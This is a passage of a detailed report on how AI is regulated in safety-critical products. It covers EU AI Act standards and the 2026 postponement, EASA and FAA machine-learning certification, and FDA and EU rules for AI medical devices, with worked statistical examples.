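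The Commission can adopt common specifications as substitutes when standards are missing or inadequate. Some of the product laws listed in Annex I let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. Under the Act, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied AI standards or common specifications covering every requirement for high-risk systems.

A manufacturer of lifts with a learned safety component can't assess itself until the AI standards exist, but a company that sells hiring software can. Perhaps nobody outside the software company will check how it interprets "appropriate" unless an authority investigates later.

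### Where the standards stand

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The only harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal so far is EN 18286, which was added in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the provider's internal procedures, so no provider can yet claim a presumption of conformity for Articles 9 or 12 to 15.

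The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is fairly far along, and DIN, the German standards body, took public comments on it until 7 October 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) describes its contents. The draft groups oversight measures into three types: reviewing outputs afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and watching continuously. The provider would consider how quickly a person has to react, and one clause covers systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. Other clauses cover testing for automation bias, help with interpreting outputs, and the functions a person needs to override a system or bring it to a safe state. The bias test is probably the most useful addition, since it would let an assessor measure automation bias, which Article 14 only mentions.

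CEN's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026. It makes the required level of traceability depend on the harm that could result. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must make sure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of the system's operation to confirm that it was the version on the market, working within its intended purpose. An accident investigator would want that information but would also want to know why the system gave a particular output, which the definition doesn't cover. CEN's drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management* (2026)) and cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) also went out for comment in May.

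The draft transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, is further behind. DIN dates its edition to January 2027 and still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract is about transparency. CEN expects to publish the logging standard about a year after sending it out for comment. If the transparency standard took as long, it would come out around the start of 2028, by which time Article 13 should already apply to Annex III systems.

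Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says only that it gives terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a July 2026 overview from Luxembourg, includes a European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, but no major European draft with robustness in its title. In the meantime, a provider could use the international ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers the robustness of neural networks, but this would not give a presumption of conformity.

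To save time, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a delayed AI standard with a positive result at the comment stage could skip the final vote. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version. A provider could therefore gain the presumption of conformity by following a first edition with known, uncorrected faults. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the drafting committee warned that the change could undermine consensus.

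A non-governmental organisation had already complained that private bodies were writing rules with far-reaching effects, and that the Commission wasn't doing enough to keep the process open and accountable. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, but its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

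### Complaints about vague duties

Critics say Article 15 doesn't make clear what a company has to achieve. Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck argued in 2025 that the article leaves important terms unclear, such as the requirement to perform "consistently", and that it doesn't use "robustness" as machine-learning researchers do. Levy and Perl's complaint about missing numbers also applies here. One maker of X-ray software could test its classifier against 1% changes in brightness and another against 10%, and both could call the result robust, even if they followed ISO/IEC 24029-2. The usual defence is that no single figure could suit both hiring software and a medical device, and Article 8 accordingly requires providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art. That is a better reason to set different figures for different products than to let each company choose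 its own.

Critics of the explanation duties worry that companies will choose whichever explanation suits them. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail when the company and the recipient have opposing interests, because the company controls the method and its settings. The choice of baseline alone can change the answer, as it did for x2's credit in the toy network. A lender could report whichever version it preferred, because Article 86 doesn't name a method or require the independent check that Cordasco and Véliz consider essential. Defenders can reply that a radiologist, a job applicant and a regulator need different explanations, so a law that prescribed one format would fail most of them. The Court also insisted on the principles "actually applied", which gives a judge some basis for rejecting a self-serving explanation, at least under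 the GDPR.

The gap in Article 15 looks easier to close than the gap for explanations. A committee for one type of product could list disturbances and set a maximum failure rate, and people could argue about the figures. No comparable figure exists for whether an explanation is meaningful. The nearest substitute would be to test whether people who receive the explanation make better decisions, which neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires.

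### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The regulation that made this change is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its right to an explanation may formally have applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the legislators also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A person who invokes the right before December 2027 may therefore struggle to show that it applies to any system.

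EU legislators moved the machinery regulation from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which already covered aviation, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to a factory robot with a learned safety component. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the Act.

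For products that remain in Section A, including medical devices, the Commission can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 that overlap with the product's own law. These include the duties on transparency, oversight and robustness. The Commission can limit a duty only where the product law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit, and for which systems. Someone will have to decide whether, for example, a product law's general demand for reliable performance is equivalent to Article 15, which will be difficult because neither sets a numerical standard.

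The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline can keep selling the same type and model without further certification under the Act, provided the design doesn't change significantly. An X-ray classifier that first went on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15, although device law would still apply to it. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on new patients would count as a significant design change. If it does, providers have a reason not to retrain ageing models.

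## What aviation authorities demand

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, so EASA is turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules. It started with guidance, publishing Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 to give applicants an early view of what it expects. The guidance isn't binding, but EASA can apply it in individual certification projects. It covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight, but only if developers freeze the model before approval.

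EASA asks for tests, explanations and, in some cases, proofs. Where these leave too much risk, it also asks for a monitor or similar safeguard. Every applicant begins with an analysis of safety, security and ethics. The amount of further evidence depends on how much authority the system has and how bad a failure would be.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Under DO-178C, engineers trace code to requirements, which nobody can do for trained weights. EASA replaces this tracing with learning assurance, which requires the applicant to show, through planned and systematic work, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also meet its requirements with sufficient generalisation (performing well on data the model has never seen) and robustness (coping with disturbances and adverse conditions).

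The work follows a W-shaped process, which is two Vs side by side:

1. Engineers write the component's requirements, including requirements for its data.
2. They collect, label and check the data, then divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train candidate models on the training set and compare them on the validation set.
4. They verify the chosen model on the test set, which completes the first V.
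5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
6. They verify the converted model on the test set, install it in the wider system and check it against the requirements.

For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two. If the model falls short at step 4 and the team retrains it, EASA warns that the test set may no longer be valid and that the team may need a new one.

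The second V is there because conversion can change a model. Suppose the chip for the toy network stores numbers only in steps of 0.25. The 0.2 in the last line of the network becomes 0.25, which lowers every positive score by 0.05. The network still raises an alert at (0.6, 0.4), but its maximal safe radius there shrinks from 0.25 to 0.225. A proof that the original network's alert holds within a distance of 0.24 would therefore not apply to the network on the aircraft.

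### Stating where the component has to work

EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system operates, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for a more detailed description of the conditions for the learned component. For a camera system that finds runways, the operational domain might include weather and time of day. The ODD would add image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's, for example if the aircraft may fly in heavier snow than the network can handle.

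The ODD determines which data the developer needs. One method in the concept paper divides each parameter into intervals, which splits the domain into boxes, and counts the data points in each box. Five parameters with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, and a simulator could fill them all, but 20 parameters give 10²⁰, most of which will stay empty. Images are even harder to cover because, as EASA accepts, nobody can list every possible background.

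Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives for the operational design domain (ODD) without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. They developed a method and tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same use. Two competent teams can therefore follow the same guidance and declare different domains, and tests that appear to cover one team's domain may leave gaps in the other's.

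### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Such a bound limits the gap between a model's error rate during development and its error rate in service. EASA gives a classic formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how complicated a pattern this family of models can fit.

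Suppose d is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, and the developer has a million training examples. With δ at 1%, the formula gives a gap of about 23 percentage points. A network with a 1% error rate in training could have an error rate of up to about 24% in service, so the bound is useless for certification. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples.

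EASA concedes that for large models these bounds "are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". In the meantime, it suggests bounds based on a separate test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity. An applicant will therefore probably meet LM-04 with the kind of statistical bound that supporters of measured reliability recommend. Such a bound holds only if the test data resemble real flights.

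### Robustness and formal methods

Two further objectives cover disturbed inputs. LM-12 requires the applicant to verify that the trained model is stable across the whole ODD, for example when sensors are noisy. LM-13 requires "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". The test cases for LM-13 should include snow or fog for a camera, inputs from outside the ODD, and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

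The applicant sets the acceptable levels for stability, but EASA says the size of the disturbance should be representative of the operational design domain (ODD). This gives an assessor grounds to reject a proof that covers only trivial disturbances. ISO/IEC 24029-2 alone does not provide those grounds.

EASA considers formal methods a promising way to meet LM-13, but adds that "those methods appear to be limited to local evaluations". In its example, a solver searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer adds them to the training data and retrains the model. This can make the model more robust without proving anything about the retrained version.

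"Local" accurately describes proofs about image classifiers but fits the ACAS Xu proofs less well, because they cover whole ranges of encounters. Those proofs still concern only ten chosen properties, whereas LM-12 requires stability everywhere in the ODD.

Proof has a stronger role in the second V. Objective IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that conversion hasn't damaged the model's properties. EASA expects this to need "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)", although elsewhere it mentions running both versions on the same test set. The task suits a solver because the trained model serves as the specification. Engineers can check whether the two networks ever disagree by more than a stated tolerance without formally defining a runway, but this check doesn't show whether the original network was any good.

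### ForMuLA and MLEAP

EASA has supported two projects to find out which methods work in practice. The first, ForMuLA, was a study of formal methods done with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace and published in 2023. Its test case was a neural network that, like the Collins networks in the verification competition, estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical component.

A solver can check whether such a network is robust to disturbed readings, but not whether its estimates are right, which matters most to a maintenance engineer. No formula gives the true remaining life of a worn component, so the developer has to compare the estimates with data from components that have failed.

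The second project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), studied generalisation, robustness, and whether data are complete and representative. Its test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu task is defined mathematically, while the other two have to use human labels as the requirement.

MLEAP examined several ways to look for gaps in data. Principal component analysis, for instance, compresses data with many dimensions into a two- or three-dimensional plot, where an engineer can look for clusters and empty patches. But a gap can stay hidden if it lies in a dimension that the plot leaves out. Other tools measure how complex the samples are, or how closely a test set resembles a training set.

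Drawing on interim results from the MLEAP project, EASA concluded that developers have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually with extensive expert judgement. Authorities therefore had no single score to check. When EASA published Issue 02, it was still waiting for MLEAP's final results to complete its guidance on generalisation bounds and robustness.

### Explanations for two audiences

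EASA divides explanations by who needs them. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail about the model and have time to study it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff need information they can understand and use during their work.

The applicant must identify who in the technical group needs explanations, what for, and which methods will provide them. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. For image networks, EASA suggests methods such as saliency maps, simple local approximations, and images that most strongly activate parts of the network. It offers these only as examples and sets no minimum accuracy for them.

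EASA also puts performance before explanation. It calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it says is "impractical" without confidence in how the model performs. Vinuesa and colleagues would give explanations a more independent role, using them to find failures that performance tests miss. EASA leaves some room for this, since it admits the W-shaped process may not reveal enough about a neural network's inner design.

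Much of what EASA files under explainability is really monitoring. Of the nine technical objectives, only the first three concern explanations in the usual sense. The other six require the system to:

- indicate how confident it is in each output
- check that its inputs are within the ODD
- check that its outputs are within their performance limits
- check that its confidence is high enough
- include the results of these checks in the recorded data
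- record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards

For an airborne system, the recording must survive a crash and let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. They could then replay those inputs through a copy of the frozen model.

The explanation pilots and controllers need depends on how much the system does. A display that highlights nearby aircraft only helps the pilot see them (Level 1A), so EASA considers existing rules on cockpit design sufficient. Systems that help the pilot choose an action (Level 1B) or act under the pilot's oversight (Level 2) must provide explanations. EASA wants to assess these for understandability, relevance, level of detail, timing and validity. It doesn't treat increasing trust as their only purpose, and notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust.

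### When nobody can open the model

EASA accepts that "the 'AI black box' may not always be opened to a sufficient extent". Once applicants have planned the rest of the evidence, they must judge whether it covers the objectives for explainability and learning assurance well enough. If it doesn't, they add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation.

EASA's main example of a safeguard is a monitor that checks the learned component's output, disables the component when necessary and hands over to a traditional backup, much as in the Simplex architecture. EASA also mentions letting users switch the function off if wrong outputs distract them. The monitor and backup become part of the safety assessment and may have to be independent of the learned component.

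An applicant may use this block to cover gaps in explanation and learning assurance, but not in the safety assessment, security or ethics. A monitor can't replace the safety assessment, for example, because until the applicant has worked out what happens when the network fails, nobody knows which failures the monitor has to catch.

### The ceiling

EASA will initially accept no learned component at Level A or B, the two highest assurance levels for aircraft. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it will accept only Level D. EASA's reasons are that it has little operational experience with this guidance and that nobody has yet established a means of compliance with some of the hardest objectives for the most critical systems. For unsupervised learning, it names the generalisation bounds as one of the deciding factors.

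The level at which EASA set its limit is consistent with how much testing each level would require, although EASA doesn't give this as a reason. Under European guidance for large aeroplanes, failures with major effects (Level C) should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. An applicant could support that figure with 300,000 failure-free hours, much of it perhaps in simulation. For hazardous failures (Level B), the limit is about once in 10 million hours, so the applicant would need 30 million failure-free hours.

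EASA's guidance makes learned models ineligible for Level B functions, and neither proofs nor explanations change that. A collision-avoidance network would still be ineligible if its makers proved all ten ACAS Xu properties and gave EASA certificates the agency could check itself. A readable additive model faces the same limit as a deep network, because the guidance applies to any model that learns from data. EASA does note that simpler models may generalise better and are easier to explain, which could help their makers meet the objectives at Level C.

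This policy is cautious, perhaps too cautious for small, well-specified networks. A solver can check such a network in ways that are not possible for an image classifier, but the same limit applies to both. EASA set the limit because methods are missing, so new methods could lead it to change the limit. It says it will revisit the limit as experience grows.

In conventional design, engineers can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level because an independent part protects against its failure. EASA rules out such reductions for items within a learned component. A network inside a Level A function therefore still seems to count as Level A, which EASA won't accept, even if it is surrounded by a certified monitor and backup. This is a serious problem for the argument that a certifier can concentrate on the monitor.

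EASA observes that its safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write down the facts and rules that the system reasons from.

### From guidance to rules

EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists the proposal's main subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and says it covers data-driven systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The proposal's scope is therefore close to that of Issue 02.

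The proposal sets out a general framework, and a second will apply it to the rules for particular domains. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but in September 2026 Ryan still described it as a future step, and EASA hadn't yet responded to comments on the first. Until both become law, applicants have to agree with EASA on the evidence for each project.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

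If no one supervises a Level 3 system, no pilot or controller can use an explanation to catch a mistake as it happens. Engineers and investigators can still use explanations before and after a flight, but safety during the flight would have to depend on the system's tested performance and on automatic safeguards.

Large language models are further from approval. In Issue 02, EASA included them in the scope of its long-term plans but not in the guidance itself. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its own AI event that month.

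### How the FAA's approach differs

The FAA began work on machine learning later than EASA and has put individual projects before general rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the aviation industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, calls EASA's approach "top-down, standards-first" and the FAA's "bottom-up, applications-first". In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to work within existing rules where possible and to start with functions where a failure would do little harm. Where existing methods don't fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on a new one and record it in an issue paper.

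Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function needs only Level D assurance. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), an account of the data and training, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules.

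Bezzecchi and colleagues mention neither explanations nor formal proofs in their summary of that evidence. This makes sense for optional advice to a pilot, especially as engineers can compare the network's answer with the older algorithm's. It gives little reason to think that the same evidence would be enough for a Level C function.

The two authorities also disagree about what an assessor should examine. EASA's learning assurance gives a good deal of weight to the development process, such as how the team collected and labelled its data. The FAA would rather evaluate the finished model. It has told companies that they will need to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

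| Characteristic | What the applicant has to establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD and outside it |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be in use |
| Level of confidence | How good its outputs are, as a statistical measure |
| Sensitivity | How much an output changes when an input is disturbed |
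| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

Most of these are measurements. A proof could help with sensitivity, because a solver can bound how far an output moves. Explanation isn't on the list, although Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the roadmap as requiring that people can understand or oversee an AI system's decisions. Under that interpretation, oversight could be enough without an explanation, since a pilot can oversee an altitude recommendation without knowing how the network produced it.

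Each approach can miss problems that the other might catch. A team can follow a careful process and still produce a poor model, which the FAA's tests might reveal. A model can also do well on a test set that has the same labelling errors as its training data, and an assessor would find those errors only by examining how the team made the data.

### The joint standard

Manufacturers want one set of evidence that both authorities will accept, as they have with DO-178C. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, has been working on a shared standard since 2019. The standard, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, adopts learning assurance and the W-shaped process.

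SAE International and EUROCAE have not yet published their joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. In a presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their committee reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* listing still shows a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including example uses, is due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to apply the standard without worked examples.

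The first edition will cover only supervised learning with frozen models. It also limits the highest assurance level it covers, and for air traffic systems that limit is one level higher than EASA's. Those systems use two other scales, SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the most demanding.

| | Aircraft systems | Air traffic, SWAL scale | Air traffic, AL scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02, supervised learning | Up to Level C | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
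| EASA Issue 02, unsupervised learning | Level D only | 4 only | 5 only |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, 2025 draft | Up to Level C | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |

An air traffic supplier could therefore follow the standard at SWAL 2 and still find that EASA won't accept the system, unless EASA has raised its limit by then.

The 2025 draft standard leaves human factors to separate work. EASA treats explanations for pilots and controllers as part of human factors, so the standard probably won't show applicants how to provide them. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the standard's approach to safety as performance-based, on the grounds that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

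Neither EASA nor the FAA had fully committed to the draft when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote. EASA was worried that it would arrive too late for the European rules and wanted it to keep covering air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The FAA objected to its emphasis on process. If the two can't agree, a manufacturer may have to prepare one file on how it built a network and another on how the finished network performs.

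## What medical device regulators demand

In the US, a good explanation can help exempt medical software from device regulation, so that it needs no authorisation, whereas an aircraft maker must get a learned component certified even if it can explain the component perfectly. Congress created the medical exemption in 2016 for some of the decision-support software that advises clinicians on tests and treatments. For software with a medical purpose that falls outside the exemption, the FDA mainly asks how well it performs.

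### When an explanation removes the need for approval

Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
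3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading. It is non-binding guidance that the FDA issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that the maker tell clinicians:

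- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs and how to obtain them
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, on what data and with what results
- the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values

Most of this concerns where the advice comes from. The clinician doesn't need to understand the arithmetic, and the FDA includes machine learning among the approaches a maker may summarise in plain language. A neural network could therefore qualify in principle.

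The FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies can avoid regulation because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments does neither, so it is a device. A third program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is also a device, partly because the doctor can't find out which variables most influenced the advice.

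The maker of the mammogram program could try to fill that gap with a feature attribution. But the credits might change with the baseline, as they did for the toy network, and the FDA sets no test of whether such a list is accurate. It says only that some developers may need usability testing, which can show that doctors understand an explanation but not that it is true. Software that meets the criteria also skips FDA review before sale, so a company can qualify for the exemption with an explanation that nobody outside the company has checked.

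Doctors may not have time to read an explanation when a decision is urgent. The FDA treats software for such decisions as failing the independent-review criterion, because automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, however clear its explanations are. The readable pneumonia model from the 1990s data might also fail the criterion. Its inputs come from patient records and a doctor can inspect every term, but the FDA could well consider hospital admission a time-critical decision.

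In 2022, the FDA said that software giving one specific answer, instead of a list of options, was a device. The 2026 guidance removed this language, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

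Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, while JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* finds a significant one. The change makes the explanation more important. A doctor given one recommendation can accept it without making the choice that a list of options requires, so the stated basis may be the only thing that prompts the doctor to question it.

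### What the X-ray classifier's maker has to show

The chest X-ray classifier analyses a medical image, so it fails the first criterion and no explanation can exempt it. A program that reads the radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a suggested diagnosis might avoid regulation, even though it may be just as opaque.

Many devices of this kind reach the US market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, September 2026) reported such a clearance for software that detects and locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. Its developers derived it from a foundation model, which is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt. Because the finished product looks for named findings,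 its developers can still test it against labelled images.

The FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that its 67 pages cover a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. Finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

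The draft recommends that makers report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant subgroups. For the classifier, the central figure is sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases that it finds. Suppose the maker tests it on 300 patients with confirmed pneumonia and it finds 276, or 92%. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

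Here p is 0.92, n is 300 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval is (0.9264 ± 0.0314) / 1.0128, or 88.4% to 94.6%. This test would be too small to support a claim of sensitivity above 90%. With the same 92% result, the maker would need about 865 pneumonia cases to raise the lower end of the interval to 90%.

The result looks less secure once the maker splits it by type of X-ray machine.

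| Pneumonia cases | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 276 | 92% | 88.4% to 94.6% |
| 240 from fixed machines | 225 | 93.8% | 89.9% to 96.2% |
| 60 from portable machines | 51 | 85% | 73.9% to 91.9% |

Staff often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so a weakness there would matter. The classifier missed 15% of the pneumonia cases X-rayed on these machines, but with only 60 such cases, the true rate could be between about 8% and 26%. Estimating it to within four percentage points would take roughly 300 such cases. The maker also has to report specificity, the share of patients without pneumonia whom the classifier correctly clears, because a classifier that flagged every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 100%.

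The draft recommends that labelling tell users what the device is for, how the maker tested it, how well it performed and where it is likely to fail. It treats tools that explain individual outputs as optional, and warns that badly designed ones can mislead users. In June 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published similar transparency principles, which ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". Ghassemi and colleagues, who would rely on validation instead of explanations of individual outputs, could accept most of these recommendations.

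Monitoring a classifier after sale is difficult. If a hospital with 100 pneumonia patients a year replaced its scanners and the classifier's sensitivity fell from 92% to 88%, the hospital would expect 12 misses a year instead of 8, a difference that could easily be chance. To detect the drop, the maker would have to combine results from many hospitals, and each would have to supply confirmed diagnoses. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes the FDA's request for advice on how to detect this kind of drift in both inputs and outputs.

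### Approving updates in advance

If monitoring reveals a problem, the maker will probably want to retrain the classifier. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission, which can discourage makers from fixing ageing models. The maker can avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new submission for each.

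Predetermined change control plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. The FDA finalised its guidance on them in December 2024, and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version. In a plan's three parts, the maker describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

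The X-ray company's plan might cover retraining on images from new hospitals and adding another brand of X-ray machine. For each update, the company could promise to use new test cases and to release the model only if the lower end of the sensitivity interval is above 88% and specificity hasn't fallen. The original classifier narrowly meets that standard. Training it to find lung cancer would change its intended use and require a separate submission.

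In Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultant who helps companies prepare such submissions describes the arrangement as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The arrangement also lets the FDA set a pass mark before anyone knows the result, whereas the AI Act leaves the pass mark to the provider.

Repeated attempts make the pass mark less strict. A retrained model whose true sensitivity is exactly 88% has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the company trains ten such models and tests each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. A sound plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger results after a failure.

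### What the public can find out

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to a 2026 report by MedTech Dive. Outsiders usually have to judge them from short public summaries and whatever the makers choose to publish.

In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined the summaries for 130 devices. For 126 of them, they found only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals have already collected. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. In 2024, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues found that 3.6% of the summaries for 692 devices reported the race or ethnicity of study participants. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues searched more widely the same year, including the scientific literature. Of 521 devices, 226 had no published clinical validation, 148 had a prospective study and 22 had a randomised trial.

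The FDA's reviewers may have seen more evidence than these counts suggest, since makers also submit confidential evidence. But a hospital choosing between two classifiers can't see that evidence. Oddly, the maker of exempt software should describe its data and study results to the doctor or risk losing the exemption, while the maker of an authorised device risks less by publishing a thin summary.

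### Two laws for one device in Europe

EU law has no equivalent exemption for software that provides explanations. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device even if a doctor can check its reasoning, and an AI device may also have to comply with the AI Act. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national regulators, and the EU's AI Board jointly published answers to common questions about this overlap in MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025).

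A device's class under device law largely determines its status under the AI Act. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need a notified body also count as high-risk AI, but that being high-risk doesn't raise a device's class. The X-ray classifier provides information for diagnosis, so it would normally need a notified body and fall under both laws. Its maker can use one quality system, one technical file and a combined assessment if these fully cover both sets of requirements.

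Device law already requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, and the sensitivity study would help with both. The EU AI Act also sets duties on interpreting outputs and on human oversight, so a European maker has to think more about explanation than an American one.

MDCG 2025-6 also covers planned updates. Under the AI Act, a change isn't a substantial modification if the provider described it in advance and the original assessment covered it. This rule resembles the FDA's change control plan, but the notified body may still have to approve the change under device law.

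Medical devices could still leave the main part of the AI Act. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device regulations to move them from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The July 2026 amendment made that move only for machinery. If the EU's legislators adopt the Commission's proposal, the classifier's AI requirements will come through device law instead.

### Devices built on language models

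US officials told MedTech Dive that the FDA hadn't yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Innolitics disagrees, citing a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says a language model talks with the patient while a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may just be about what counts as a generative device. The design resembles a runtime monitor's fallback in that engineers can check the fixed protocol by conventional means.

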